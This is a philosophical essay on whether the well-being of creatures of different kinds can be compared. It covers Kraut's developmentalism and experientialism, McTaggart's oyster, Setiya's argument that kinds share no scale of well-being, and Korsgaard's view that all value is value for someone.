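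The traditional choice of kind is the creature's species. A familiar problem is that humans have many characteristic capacities that don't seem to benefit us in themselves, including starting fires and having sex in all seasons. Perfectionists can narrow the list to our rational powers, but they then struggle to explain why Bertie Wooster, in P. G. Wodehouse's novel, benefits from a restful afternoon of throwing cards into a top hat. Antti Kauppinen has suggested that different excellences matter at different stages of life, with hard work in one's prime and leisure in old age. That might help with Angela's retirement, but not with Bertie's afternoon, because he is still young.

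Dorsey adds an objection. He imagines a society in which Neanderthals have survived and live among us, with our intellect, command of language and institutions, and with many human friends, but unable to interbreed with us. On the traditional view, what is good for a person in this society depends fundamentally on her species, which Dorsey finds absurd. He has a point against anyone who defines a creature's kind by its biological species. Thompson and Foot could reply that the standard comes from a way of living, and that Dorsey's Neanderthals live almost exactly as we do. But that reply brings back the problem of how broadly to define a kind, and Dorsey asks why nomads and settled peoples shouldn't count as different kinds, each with its own good.

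Dorsey's own proposal for *x* is *valuer*, a being that values things for its own sake. A valuer flourishes when it values coherently, values nothing unfit to be valued, and gets what it values. Human beings and the imagined Neanderthals would then share one standard. Cats, which Dorsey takes not to be valuers, would need another, and he leaves open whether the right category for a cat is predator, domestic animal or being that can feel pleasure. The choice affects which creatures share a standard. If a cat and an infant both belong to the category of beings that can feel pleasure, and this category is the one that matters for their good, the formula gives them the same standard even though they differ in species.

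### Doing without "good for"

Hurka would drop the notion of benefit that Lott and Sumner are arguing about. He thinks "good for" has several harmless uses. It can mean that something promotes health or satisfies a desire, which are matters of fact. It can also mean that something is simply good and occurs in a particular person's life. But he rejects a further kind of value that is *for* someone and can't be reduced to either of these.

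Hurka's main argument is that the further value of being good for someone adds nothing to being good. Suppose someone holds that we should promote what is good, that only what is good for individuals is good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. She concludes that we should promote only pleasure. Someone else reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps by holding that we should promote what is good and that only pleasure is good. They agree about what to do and why. If the point of the extra step is that a benefit must be related to the person who has it, the second thinker can accept this too, by holding that only states related to someone in that way are good. If the point is that the value itself is somehow relative to that person, Hurka doesn't think anyone has explained what that means.

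Defenders of "good for" reply that Hurka's alternative treats people as containers for goodness. Kraut describes a mathematician who teaches her son mathematics only to add to the world's mathematical knowledge, not because he will enjoy it. Hurka agrees that she is cold, but he can explain why without "good for", because she neglects her son's enjoyment, which is the greater good. This seems right about the mathematician. It is less clear that his proposal removes the dispute about Angela, because one can still ask which of her two possible lives would contain more good. Von Kriegstein similarly observes that Hurka rejects the label "theory of well-being" but is interested in the same questions as those who accept it.

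### What this does to comparisons between kinds

If being good for a creature and being a good one of its kind are separate, a vet can judge a fox's legs by how foxes live, and a doctor can judge a woman's by how human beings live, while the well-being of both consists in something else, such as pleasure. Only the standards of soundness would be relative to kind, so the argument that the fox's and the woman's well-being are incomparable would lose its first premise.

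Comparison would not automatically become possible. Browning's otter example illustrates how hard it is to compare the strength of two animals' feelings. Haybron also wants to ground each individual's well-being in her own make-up rather than in facts about her species. If what counts as success differs between individuals, it could be hard to find a common scale even for two human beings, without any reference to kinds.

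If Lott is right that the two notions are inseparable, the premise stands. It is good for the fox to live as foxes live, and for the woman to live as human beings live. Hurka shows that this gives us little basis for ranking them. Kraut holds that if we can save either a plant or a human being, we should save the human being, because her flourishing is better for her than the plant's is for it. But suppose that each has developed its capacities to 80 per cent of the maximum. Each then suits its own nature to the same degree, so that can't be why the human being benefits more. Hurka thinks the claim that she does can only rest on the thought that human capacities are better than a plant's, and better simply, not better for anyone. The same difficulty arises within a single life. Someone who has developed 80 per cent of her capacity to love has surely gained more than someone who has developed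 80 per cent of her capacity to whistle, but the equal percentages can't explain the difference.

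## Kraut's account of flourishing as the growth and use of natural powers

Richard Kraut's theory starts with what benefits a living thing, so he doesn't have to show that being a good fox benefits the fox. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he argues that plants, animals and human beings all flourish by growing, maturing and making full use of the powers they naturally have early in life in favourable conditions. Disease, injury and the loss of an organ are bad for living things because they interfere with this growth and use of their powers. Kraut calls his view developmentalism.

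Living things have different powers, so on Kraut's account they flourish in different ways. An acorn can grow roots, leaves and eventually acorns of its own. A fox cub can learn to hunt and to find its way by smell. A human infant has cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical powers, and she flourishes by developing them and enjoying their use.

Kraut thinks "good for" means the same thing in all these cases: that something suits a creature and serves it well. LeBar (2008), in *Development and Reasons*, cites Kraut's example of a man for whom a doctor's life is good because it suits him. The same life might not suit the man's brother, so what is good for a creature depends on the individual as well as its kind.

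Kraut acknowledges that we also say dry air is bad for pianos and sand is bad for watches. He explains that such statements depend on what is good for the people who use these things. A car has no flourishing of its own, so an oil change is good for it only in the sense that a working car helps people. Kraut can therefore answer the comparison between cars and cacti that troubled Groll and Lott, although a hedonist will still ask why a cactus should have a good of its own if it feels nothing.

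Kraut's best evidence comes from childhood. Desire theorists have to say which of a small child's desires determine what is good for her. If all of them do, it may be good for her to swallow a marble or throw herself from a great height, as a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. If only plans and long-term goals count, nothing is good for her yet, because she has none. Parents also try to shape what their daughter will come to want. They do so for her sake, guided by some idea of how a child grows up well, and Kraut's developmentalism is a general statement of that idea.

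Foot began with what makes a deer a good deer and left her followers to connect this with what benefits the deer. Kraut explains what makes something good of its kind in terms of benefit. Good food is good for the person who eats it, and a good wolf acts in ways that are good for itself or its pack. The reviewer doubts this explanation, since a scientist can call a virus a good specimen because it is virulent. But Kraut could give up his claim about good specimens and keep his theory of benefit. He would still have to say which powers matter, without appealing to an ideal specimen.

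### Which powers count

Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, argues that Kraut has no principled way of choosing which natural powers count toward flourishing. People can do many things, and "developing properly" may mean little more than "improving". Even a desire theorist could accept that flourishing is the growth and use of our natural powers, since those powers include forming preferences and trying to satisfy them.

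Kraut could begin with what benefits living things in general, add what is essential to human beings, and derive a list of powers. If the list then matched our judgments about good lives, that would be some evidence for the theory. He could instead begin with the judgments and adjust the list to fit them, but then the list could not explain those judgments. Sobel thinks Kraut would do best to revise each in light of the other, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This method requires a definite account of what human flourishing has in common with the flourishing of plants and animals, which Sobel cannot find in Kraut's book. Rosalind Hursthouse, another Aristotelian, at least asks how well a creature survives and reproduces.

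Kraut suggests that pain is often a disorder of the sensory system, which would make it bad for us in the way disease is bad for any organism. But if a woman with a broken ankle feels pain, her senses are working as they should, and Sobel notes that feeling nothing might be a further disorder. Kraut could call her senses disordered because the pain they produce is bad for her, but then he would be assuming the badness he set out to explain.

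People can also develop a talent for cruelty and enjoy using it. Kraut rejects the idea that this is good for them, and he treats developmentalism as a generalisation about what is good for us, with exceptions for such cases. This makes the theory much weaker, because most good things might involve the use of natural powers even if that isn't what makes them good. Something other than the use of powers must also determine which cases are exceptions.

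Kraut (2013) gives a partial answer in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, where he defends starting from our judgments. He argues that if we list the things that make very different human lives good, we will find that they are all related to the flourishing of our natural capacities. This is a discovery if we made the list first and the pattern could have failed to appear. The pattern also excludes some things. Being rich or famous is not in itself the use of a natural power, and in *What Is Good and Why* Kraut counts wealth and fame as worthless in themselves. But he says the same of domination, even though it can take considerable social and cognitive skill.

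The reply therefore supports developmentalism as a description of most human goods, but it doesn't show that the use of our powers is what makes these things good. It is less helpful with other creatures, such as foxes, because we can't check a list of their goods against their own reports about their lives, as we can with people.

### Why full use is not a measure

An oak that has stood for three hundred years in good soil, with deep roots, a full crown and heavy crops of acorns, uses its powers fully. So does a woman who has work she is good at, close friends, an ear for music and good health. But Hurka's point about equal percentages implies that they need not be equally well off, just as a full cup and a full bath don't hold the same amount of water. We can measure the water in litres, but developmentalism has no corresponding unit of well-being.

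Let *f*₁ be how fully a creature uses its first power, from 0 to 1, and *v*₁ how much well-being the full use of that power would give it. If well-being is the sum of what each power contributes, the creature's total is *v*₁*f*₁ + *v*₂*f*₂ + …, with one term for each power. According to Kraut's formula, higher values of *f* are better for the creature. To compare the oak with the woman, we also need the values of *v*, measured in the same unit for both.

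Sobel reports that Kraut gives cognitive, emotional, social and physical powers roughly equal weight within a human life, and that his only argument is that there is no reason to think otherwise. Even if Kraut is right, we can't infer how much a human's power of thought counts compared with a bat's, or with an oak's power to grow.

If we compare creatures by counting all their powers equally, the ranking depends on how we divide those powers, and developmentalism gives us no reason to prefer one division to another. On Kraut's list a human being has five powers: cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical. A bat arguably has the same five, so a thriving bat would be exactly as well off as a thriving human. If we divide cognition into memory, language, mathematics and long-term planning, and credit the bat only with memory, the human has eight powers and the bat still has five. If we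 keep cognition whole and divide the senses instead, the human has nine powers and the bat has ten, because it has echolocation as well as our five senses.

The traditional alternative gives reason a special place. LeBar points out that for the ancient Greeks practical wisdom directed the development of our other powers, whereas Kraut treats reason as one power among several. But a human life could need reason to organise it and still be no better than a life that needs no organising. Kraut needs a further principle to support his claim that a human being's flourishing is better for her than a plant's is for it.

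### From powers to experience

Kraut's later work supplies a ranking, but it rests on a different theory of well-being, which he calls experientialism. He defends it in *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, and develops it further in *The Quality of Life* (2018). According to experientialism, well-being consists of many goods, all of which are experiences, and pleasure is only one of them. For example, someone who had looked forward to hearing an orchestra would be disappointed to receive the pleasure of the concert without the sound.

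Kraut supports this view with an example from Aristotle, who argued that happiness requires virtuous activity, not just virtue, because a virtuous person might sleep through her whole life. Kraut thinks the sleeper mainly lacks conscious experience. He adds the case of a mathematician who solves a problem in her sleep and remembers nothing when she wakes, and concludes that solving it did her no good.

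Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, describes this as a break with Kraut's earlier view, because he now values the use of our powers only for the conscious experience it brings. She prefers the earlier view. She argues that the mathematician's sleep was wasted partly because the mathematician can't write up the proof or discuss it with colleagues. She also argues that even if good activities are conscious, it doesn't follow that we do them for the sake of the experience. Theunissen thinks a novelist's life goes better if readers appreciate her book, even if the novelist never finds out. If she is right, ranking lives by their experiences leaves out part of what makes them good.

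The change makes comparisons between kinds easier. In his book, Kraut holds that a pleasure can't vary in value merely because of what sort of creature feels it. A creature's kind still limits which experiences it can have, but it no longer determines what those experiences are worth. Kraut can therefore rank a human life above an oyster's without asking how well each lives by the standard of its kind. If experientialism holds for every living thing, the oak has no well-being to compare, since it presumably experiences nothing.

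### McTaggart's oyster

The comparison with an oyster comes from *The Nature of Existence* (1927), by the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. He imagined a creature with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, and compared it with a human who enjoyed a million years of knowledge, virtue and love. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better than the human one if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better. Kraut shortens the human life to eighty-five or ninety years and assumes that the oyster feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure.

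McTaggart adds up the value of the oyster's days. If each day is worth a small amount *e* and the human life is worth *H*, the oyster's life is worth more than the human's once it lasts longer than *H*/*e* days. If the human life is worth a million times as much as one of the oyster's days, this takes a little more than 2,700 years.

Kraut considers four ways to resist this conclusion:

- **The oyster's days do not add up.** It may want to eat now, but it has no desire to eat tomorrow and no idea of itself as lasting. It has one good today and another tomorrow, without ever having more good over time.
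- **Its pleasures stop being good for it.** The oyster goes on feeling pleasure, but after some days or years the pleasure adds nothing to its well-being.
- **Its pleasures add less and less.** If the first day added 1 unit of well-being and each later day added half as much as the day before, the total would never reach 2.
- **Human goods belong to a higher order.** Enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure, even if every day of that pleasure is worth as much as the first.

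Kraut chooses the last of these. He can't accept that the oyster's pleasures lose their value, because he argues in *Well-Being and Time*, a chapter of the 2018 book, that the goods that make up well-being do not diminish in value over time. Jeff McMahan, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the point about the oyster's days is compatible with Kraut's choice and strengthens it. He says an endless oyster life would be no different from an endless series of oysters that each lived for a few hours or days. But if the days don't add up, we are comparing a single day of an oyster's life with a human life, and still need a reason to rank the human life higher.

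Kraut illustrates higher orders with two students. One writes many papers that earn a C, and the other writes fewer papers that earn an A. Writing more C papers would not make the first the better student. Kraut calls goods of different orders incommensurable, meaning that we can rank them but no exchange rate holds between them.

The idea is coherent, and it blocks McTaggart's arithmetic, because no *n* is large enough for the value of the oyster's life to equal the human's. But Kraut also says that oyster-like pleasures are immeasurably lower in value than the goods of a good human life, and that a person who could have nothing else would have good reason to hope to die. McMahan objects that people sometimes reasonably prefer lying in the sun to hearing great music. He describes an unreflective castaway who basks on the beach, bathes in warm water and eats coconuts. The man's well-being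 is low, but his life could still be worth living. This seems right, and Kraut can accept it without giving up higher orders, because a small good can be worth having even if no amount of it equals a rich human life.

Creatures between the oyster and the human raise a more serious problem. A fox plays as a cub, explores, and feeds its young. If its experiences belong to the lower order, even a million years of contented fox life are worth less than one good human life. If some of them belong to the higher order, the fox and the human share a kind of good, and we again need to know how much each has. We can infer from Kraut's definition what follows from a difference of order, but not how to find out whether two creatures' experiences differ in order.

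### Judging a life one has not lived

A sceptic may ask why the oyster's pleasure, if it lasts long enough, should never outweigh ninety years of human goods. Kraut replies that "no explanation is needed". He has experienced both a mildly pleasant taste and some of the great goods of human life. He thinks this justifies his judgment that enough of those goods is better than the mild taste for any length of time, even if he can't say why. John Stuart Mill similarly appeals to people who have known both of two pleasures.

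McTaggart's oyster is imaginary, and he specified that its pleasures are faint and simple, so it matters less than it might seem that Kraut has never lived as an oyster. If a faint human pleasure is similar enough to the oyster's, Kraut has experienced both sides of the comparison.

Kraut's experience is weaker evidence about duration. McTaggart could agree that an hour of music is much better than an hour of mild pleasure, because his argument requires only that the mild pleasure be worth something. They disagree about the value of thousands of years of mild pleasure, which nobody has experienced. Kraut may be right that no length of time would be enough, but he is extrapolating from short episodes.

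Real animals are harder to judge. Thomas Nagel argued that imagining yourself living as a bat would not tell you how the bat experiences its life, a point that *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* discusses. A person who imagines hanging upside down in the dark all day may think of boredom and sore feet. The bat may feel neither, and echolocation may give it experiences unlike anything in human life. Kraut's appeal to experience can't show that those experiences are of a lower order.

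Kraut does have a good reason not to leave the matter to the creature itself. He imagines a three-year-old who enters Nozick's experience machine, a device that produces any experience its user chooses, because she wants to taste chocolate cake without interruption. Under Nozick's rules she comes out every two years to choose her next experiences, and because she has known nothing better, she keeps choosing cake. She is fully satisfied but is missing a great deal. Kraut concludes that people are not the final authorities on how well their own lives are going. The same holds for a contented oyster. But adults can judge the child's choice with some confidence because they were once children and have found out what comes later. They have never been foxes or bats, so they lack that basis for judging those animals' lives.

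### Minds richer than ours

A human being could be in the child's position compared with some other mind. Kraut attributes the value of human experience partly to the many components it unites, including perception, thought, desire and emotion. He also mentions its depth in time, since someone listening to music hears each moment in light of what she remembers and expects. He says this integrated complexity makes our experience better than an oyster's simple consciousness.

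A hypothetical being might have several senses we lack, hear a whole symphony as we hear a single phrase, and remember every year of its life as vividly as the present. Its experience would be more complex and more unified than ours. If complexity and unity make our lives better than the oyster's, they presumably make this being's life better than ours. Its goods might even belong to a higher order, in which case no human life, however long and happy, would be as good as a sufficient amount of what this being enjoys.

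Kraut could object that added complexity doesn't always improve an experience. A crowded painting is not always better than a spare one, and human beings may already have most of the complexity that matters. But he would then need to explain why the difference between an oyster and a human being matters so much when the difference between a human being and this richer mind does not. Alternatively, he could rely only on what people have experienced and say that we have no evidence about such a mind. That would leave open whether its life, or the bat's, is better than ours.

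## The argument that kinds share no scale of well-being

Kraut ranks a human life above an oyster's and then looks for something to justify the ranking. Kieran Setiya (2018), in *Humanism*, takes the more radical view that some questions of this sort have no answer, such as whether a flourishing whale is better off than a flourishing carp. Browning would say that the evidence about two such animals leaves several answers open, but on Setiya's view even complete evidence would not supply an answer.

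His argument runs as follows:

1. Each kind of creature has its own standard of flourishing, which depends on how that kind lives.
2. No further standard of flourishing applies to creatures of every kind.
3. So there is no answer to the question whether a flourishing whale is better off than a flourishing carp.

The argument also needs the assumption that one creature can be better off than another only by a standard that covers both. The whale does well by the standard for whales and the carp by the standard for carp, but no standard covers both. The same applies to gains, because on this view a creature gains by coming closer to meeting the standard for its kind. Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion from a different claim, that all value is value for someone.

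Setiya uses the argument to defend the view that we have a reason to care about our fellow human beings which does not extend to other animals, and which applies equally to people born with severe cognitive disabilities. Peter Singer calls such views speciesist and compares them with racism, because he thinks equal interests should count equally, whoever has them. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, explains what "equal" means in this principle. A fox's interest in a meal equals a man's interest in a coat if the meal would raise the fox's welfare by exactly as much as the coat would raise the man's. If Setiya is right, interests cannot be equal across kinds, so nobody can accuse him of neglecting an animal's equal interest. But Lee notes that we also need the notion of equal interests to say what a speciesist believes. If interests could not be equal across kinds, Singer's principle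 would apply only within a kind, and neither the principle nor its denial would apply between a fox and a person.

Lee objects that Setiya's argument relies on variabilism, the view that different things are good for different sorts of creature. Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) argues that the great differences in creatures' natures and capacities do not support that view. Setiya's argument can work without variabilism, however, which weakens the objection. Prinzing's formula is the same for all creatures, and it also provides no scale for comparing their well-being.

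Variabilism would not be enough to establish Setiya's conclusion anyway. Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, defends a version on which the same thing may improve one life and not another. He imagines two prisoners whose solitary lives have been equally miserable. Shortly before they die, someone leaves a note in one cell saying that gorillas cannot swim. The prisoner who reads it gains knowledge but seems no better off than the other, although Fletcher thinks knowledge sometimes improves a life. We can still judge that the two prisoners are about equally badly off, and that both are worse off than a contented scholar whose life is better for what she knows. So even if different things benefit a whale and a carp, Setiya still has to show that no common standard measures the benefits.

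### Language in a human life and a parrot's

The first premise is easiest to accept when two creatures have the same ability but seem to need different things. *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (Elizabeth Anderson, 2005) supposes that chimpanzees and parrots can learn language up to the level of a human toddler. Some humans can't get beyond that level either. Anderson thinks that all these humans have a right to be taught a language, but that it would be absurd to say the same of every chimpanzee and parrot.

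Anderson attributes the difference to how each species lives. Human life requires language, so a person who can learn only a little of it is at a grave disadvantage. The same limit is no disadvantage to a parrot, because parrots get along well without language. Anderson accepts that language may still be good for parrots and chimpanzees, since those that have learned to communicate with people seem to enjoy it even when it brings them no food. But she holds that they do not need it and are not harmed by going without it.

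This is good evidence that a creature's kind affects what counts as a deprivation for it, but weaker evidence that kinds have no common scale. A hedonist could say that a person with little language will probably be lonely among people who talk all day, whereas a parrot among parrots will not. Anderson seems to compare the two when she says that every human being has a "profound interest" in learning a language. Setiya could accept that remark as a comparison within each life, meaning that language matters a great deal compared with other human goods and very little compared with the other things that are good for a parrot.

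Another of Anderson's examples is harder to explain this way. Some rats live only in people's houses and would die if driven out. She finds it hard to believe that our interest in keeping droppings out of the bedroom outweighs the rat's interest in avoiding a painful death. Setiya could say that the death is a severe loss by the standard for rats and the dirty bedroom a minor one by the standard for people. But to conclude that the rat loses more, we would have to assume that a severe loss for any creature is greater than a minor loss for any other. That assumption is doubtful. Being pulled up is about the worst thing that can happen to a nettle, yet few people would say that the nettle loses more than the gardener it has stung. The rat's loss seems greater than ours largely because its death is painful, and people know what pain is like.

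### Pain and percentiles

Setiya considers three ways we appear to compare creatures of different kinds: by the intensity of their pain, by their percentile within their kind, and by the strength of our reasons to help them.

A defender of Setiya's argument can accept that a burn hurts a man more than a scratch hurts a fox, because this only compares two feelings. How bad each pain is for the creature that feels it is a further question, and on a kind-relative account the answer depends on the place of pain in the life of each kind. *Prudential Perfectionism* discusses one such answer, from the philosopher Gwen Bradford. She suggests that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is part of our nature, so someone in pain is failing to exercise a natural capacity well. The same is presumably true of foxes. But if this failure is what makes pain bad, we still don't know whether the fox's failure is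 as bad for the fox as the man's is for him. Dorsey objects that Bradford's reasoning would also apply to capacities that have no value. Human beings characteristically have sex in any season, yet a person who is attracted to sex only in winter is not worse off for failing to exercise that capacity.

A simpler explanation is that pain is bad for a creature because of how it feels. Two equally intense pains would then be equally bad in themselves, whoever felt them, much as Kraut came to think that a pleasure's value does not depend on the kind of creature that feels it. For severe pain, this explanation is more believable than the kind-relative one. If a fox and a man each spend an hour in equal agony, it is hard to see how the natural history of foxes could make the hour less bad for the fox. So pain probably lets us compare creatures of different kinds in one respect. It does not help with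 Setiya's own example, since a flourishing whale and a flourishing carp may both have very little pain.

Percentiles seem to offer a way to compare whole lives. A fox at the 90th percentile is better off than nine foxes in ten, and we can establish this by ranking foxes, without any unit of well-being. Setiya discusses a fox and a drowning man. Suppose that the fox is drowning too and that, if rescued, the man would live at the 30th percentile for humans and the fox at the 90th percentile for foxes (the figures are invented). If we treated these ranks as levels of well-being, we would have to conclude that the fox has the better life ahead and therefore more to lose.

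That conclusion is hard to accept, and the ranks do not support it. Each rank gives a creature's position in its own population, and creatures with equal ranks need not have equally good lives. This is true even if, as Tatjana Višak argues, the best-off squirrel fares as well as the best-off human. A creature's percentile can also change when its life does not. If mange spreads through a region, a healthy fox may rise from the 50th percentile to the 90th only because other foxes are sick.

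Percentiles don't even measure flourishing within a kind, as Thompson's example of the umbrella jelly illustrates. Nearly all the jelly's eggs die, so one that survives to become a polyp has already done better than almost every other member of its species, even though it has not yet lived the life of an adult jellyfish.

### Goods that kinds share

Setiya's second premise, that no further standard applies to every kind, seems weaker given what different kinds have in common. A whale and a carp both grow, feed, sense their surroundings and reproduce, and disease interferes with all of these in both.

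Aristotle held that a creature flourishes mainly by exercising well the functions that are distinctive of its kind. Alexander Pruss (2025), who works in the Aristotelian tradition, agrees about human beings in *Aristotle on flourishing*, because he thinks reasoning is central to our flourishing. But he thinks functions shared across kinds make up most of an animal's good. Cats and bears seem to flourish mainly through things they both do, including growing, hunting and feeding, and what is peculiar to cats is not central to a cat's good. He considers dividing organisms into just three kinds (plants, brute animals and rational animals) so that cats and bears would share a nature. Plants pose a difficulty because they presumably flourish by growing and reproducing, which animals also do. He concludes that we should stop looking for what is distinctive and say that each organism's nature sets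 priorities among its functions.

In an earlier post, Pruss (2015) placed a human being and a panda on one scale of flourishing. He imagined a person so disabled that his intellectual capacities match the panda's. Pruss sets zero at something like non-existence, or the bare existence of a rock, and argues that adding the same goods to each life brings both to the same level. He gives each of them 1,000 units, though he warns readers not to take the numbers seriously. He thinks that misfortune, unlike flourishing, depends on what is normal for the kind.

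This scale requires a given amount of a shared good to count as much in one life as in another. Suppose we could score animals on feeding and on the use of their senses in the same units, and a cat scored 6 on each while a bear scored 4 on each. If every unit adds the same amount to either animal's well-being, the cat's total is 12 and the bear's is 8. But if a unit adds twice as much to a bear's life as to a cat's, the bear's total is 16, and it is better off despite having less of both goods. The priorities that Pruss later described would not settle which weighting is right. We could use them to compare how much feeding and sensing count in a bear's life, but not to compare either with feeding in a cat's life.

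Some comparisons don't depend on these weights. Suppose the bear is starving, sick and in constant pain, so that its life is bad for it in every respect, while the cat's life is good for it in every respect. Whatever positive weights we use, the cat's total is above zero and the bear's is below it. To conclude that the cat is better off, we need only assume that zero, the point where the good and bad in a life balance, is the same level of well-being for both.

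Setiya could resist even this comparison. A good knife is not better than a bad stomach, because there is nothing that the knife is better *as*, and he could say the same of a cat doing well as a cat and a bear doing badly as a bear. The parallel works for being a good example of a kind, but much less well for what benefits an animal. If nobody can help the bear, dying soon may be better for it, whereas dying soon would deprive the cat of a good life. Someone who accepts both claims but denies that the cat is better off seems to be using "better off" in an unusual sense.

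Shared goods therefore let us rank many good lives above many bad ones across kinds. They are much less useful for ranking two good lives, partly because the goods are shared only when we describe them in general terms. Anderson thinks a scavenger's good includes foraging as well as getting enough to eat. Zoo bears become bored because they have so little foraging to do, and she thinks losing the chance to forage would be bad for them even if they didn't mind. This is partly why she approves of Yellowstone rangers' decision to stop feeding grizzly bears. If she is right, two equally well-nourished animals may differ in how much good their feeding does them, depending on how their kinds get food.

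Anderson makes an exception that favours a common standard. She excludes behaviour that is typical of a species but tends to cause the animal serious injury, sickness or death, as some reproductive behaviour does. This suggests that she treats these harms as bad for an animal of any kind, even when they are a normal result of how its species lives. Lott would reply that they are bad because they prevent the animal from doing the other things its kind does. Either way, a whale and a carp can both suffer these harms, and a whale that avoids them may be no better or worse off than a carp that does too.

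### Comparing reasons to help

People who make decisions about animals can't always wait for philosophers to agree. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that even mild measures, such as giving factory chickens larger cages or banning the cutting of live eels, require comparing welfare between species. If Setiya's conclusion left us unable to say whether the chickens' gain outweighs the loss to people, that would be a strong reason to reject it.

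Setiya can avoid this result because he allows that the strength of our reasons is a common scale. Our reason to rescue the drowning man can be stronger than our reason to rescue the fox, even if there is no answer to which of them would gain more. Similarly, someone who has promised to attend a friend's lecture can judge that the promise matters more than helping a neighbour move house, without thinking that keeping it would produce a larger benefit.

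But the reasons to rescue the fox and the man are more alike than that, because each is a reason to help a creature for its own sake. Such a reason is plausibly stronger when the help does more good. If so, we might be able to infer the size of the benefits from the strength of our reasons. Pruss seems to do this when he claims that restoring the disabled man to normal functioning would add more flourishing than a panda's whole life contains. In support, he says that we should kill the panda if doing so would yield a drug to restore the man.

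But the strength of a reason may depend on more than the size of the benefit. Let *b* be how much a creature would gain, *k* how much each unit of its gain matters morally, and *R* the strength of our reason to help, so that *R* = *kb*. Suppose our reason to treat a man's broken leg is ten times as strong as our reason to treat a fox's. The man might gain ten times as much, with *k* the same for both. He might instead gain twice as much, with each unit of his gain mattering five times as much, or they might gain equally, with his gain mattering ten times as much. We can work out their relative benefits from the strength of our reasons only if we already know how *k* differs between them. Singer's principle makes *k* equal, but Setiya thinks we have reasons to care about human beings that don't extend to other animals, so he need not accept that assumption. He can also say that no way of dividing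 *R* into *k* and *b* is correct, because no common quantity *b* measures both the man's gain and the fox's.

A critic might propose that we choose the scale on which equally strong reasons correspond to equal benefits. As Nebel observes in *Utils and Shmutils*, the facts about well-being don't single out one scale, just as several scales can represent the same physical quantity. But if one plank is longer than another in metres, it is also longer in feet, whereas the three divisions above give different answers about whether the man gains more than the fox. Choosing one of them would therefore be more than a choice of units. The proposal would also make Singer's principle true by definition, since interests would count as equal only when they mattered equally. Lee insists that the principle is a substantive claim, which people can deny. And if we define benefits by the strength of our reasons,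 the man's larger gain can no longer explain why we have more reason to help him.

Even among human beings, reasons are an imperfect guide to benefits. Lee mentions two views on which equal changes in welfare don't matter equally: that deserved suffering matters less than undeserved suffering, and that the welfare of the worse off matters more. If the second view is right, anyone who wants to infer benefits from reasons must first find out which creature is worse off, and whether a fox is worse off than a man is one of the questions in dispute.

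Anderson's example of the rats shows how far reasons and benefits can diverge. She thinks a painful death matters more to the rat than a clean bedroom does to us. Yet she holds that we may kill the rats, and that we owe it to other members of our society to drive them out where this is necessary to protect ourselves. She argues that rats can't adjust their behaviour to our interests, so we can't make peace with them. Someone who inferred the losses from what she thinks we should do would wrongly conclude that we have more to lose than the rat. The example supports Setiya's distinction between benefits and reasons, although she describes it with a comparison between kinds that he would reject.

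A critic could try to remove these complications by imagining a visitor, neither human nor fox, who finds the man and the fox drowning. The visitor owes nothing to either and knows of no difference in what they deserve. If being human gives the man a stronger claim on anyone who could help him, *k* still differs between the two, and the visitor can't infer the benefits any more than we can. But if that claim holds only among human beings, and the visitor still has a stronger reason to rescue the man, it is hard to see what could explain this except that he has more to gain. Setiya would then do better to say that the visitor's reasons can't be weighed against each other, and that ours can because we weigh them as human beings.

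## Korsgaard's claim that all value is value for someone

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Christine Korsgaard argues that nothing can be important without being important to someone, and nothing can be good without being good for someone. Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher, takes her ethics mainly from Kant and her account of the good mainly from Aristotle. She thinks that even a visitor who was neither human nor fox could not judge whether a drowning man matters more than a drowning fox. If the visitor cared more about the man, that would show only that the man was more important to the visitor. When the philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked whether it would make a difference if human beings were more important to God, Korsgaard answered that this alone would not make them more important absolutely.

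Korsgaard calls value of this kind *tethered*. A meal is good because it is good for the animal that eats it, and its goodness can't exist without such an animal. She allows that human beings could still matter more than foxes, but only if our good mattered more than theirs even from the foxes' own point of view, as it might if all of nature existed for our sake. She thinks only an outdated, religious picture of the world could make this believable.

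Setiya's argument depends on each kind having its own standard of flourishing, but Korsgaard's would apply even if all creatures shared one. If pleasure were the only good for any animal, the fox's pleasure would still be good for the fox and the man's for the man, and Korsgaard would still deny that either of them mattered more in absolute terms.

Korsgaard argues for tethering partly by arguing against G. E. Moore, who held in the early twentieth century that a thing is good for you if it is good in itself and you have it. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she replies that a carrot would then be good for any cat that had one. Hurka's point about oats applies to this example, since carrots may be good for rabbits only because of their effects. Her tortoise example is better, because people value friendship for its own sake. She argues that friends are good for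 us because friendship answers to something in our nature, whereas a solitary tortoise lacks nothing by having no friends, though she admits that a captive tortoise named Mzee befriended an orphaned hippopotamus. A hedonist could explain the difference by saying that people enjoy friendship and most tortoises don't. Abma's survey *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* treats it as still disputed whether all final value is value for someone.

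### Tethered value and relative value

Korsgaard rejects relativism about value, the view that some things matter to me and others matter to you, but nothing simply matters. She thinks a fox's pain is bad because it is bad for the fox, but that everyone who can think about values may have to agree that it is worth ending. If so, the pain is bad from every point of view, and she doesn't think "absolutely bad" could mean anything more.

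She takes her argument for that agreement from Kant. According to Thomas Nagel's review of her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) in The New York Review of Books, the argument is that rational beings can't act without endorsing their motives, and in doing so they treat their ends as worth pursuing from anyone's point of view. They must then grant the same standing to the ends of others. Kant limited this standing to rational beings. Korsgaard extends it to other animals because much of what we value for ourselves, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for us as animals and not as reasoners. Nagel finds the extension convincing.

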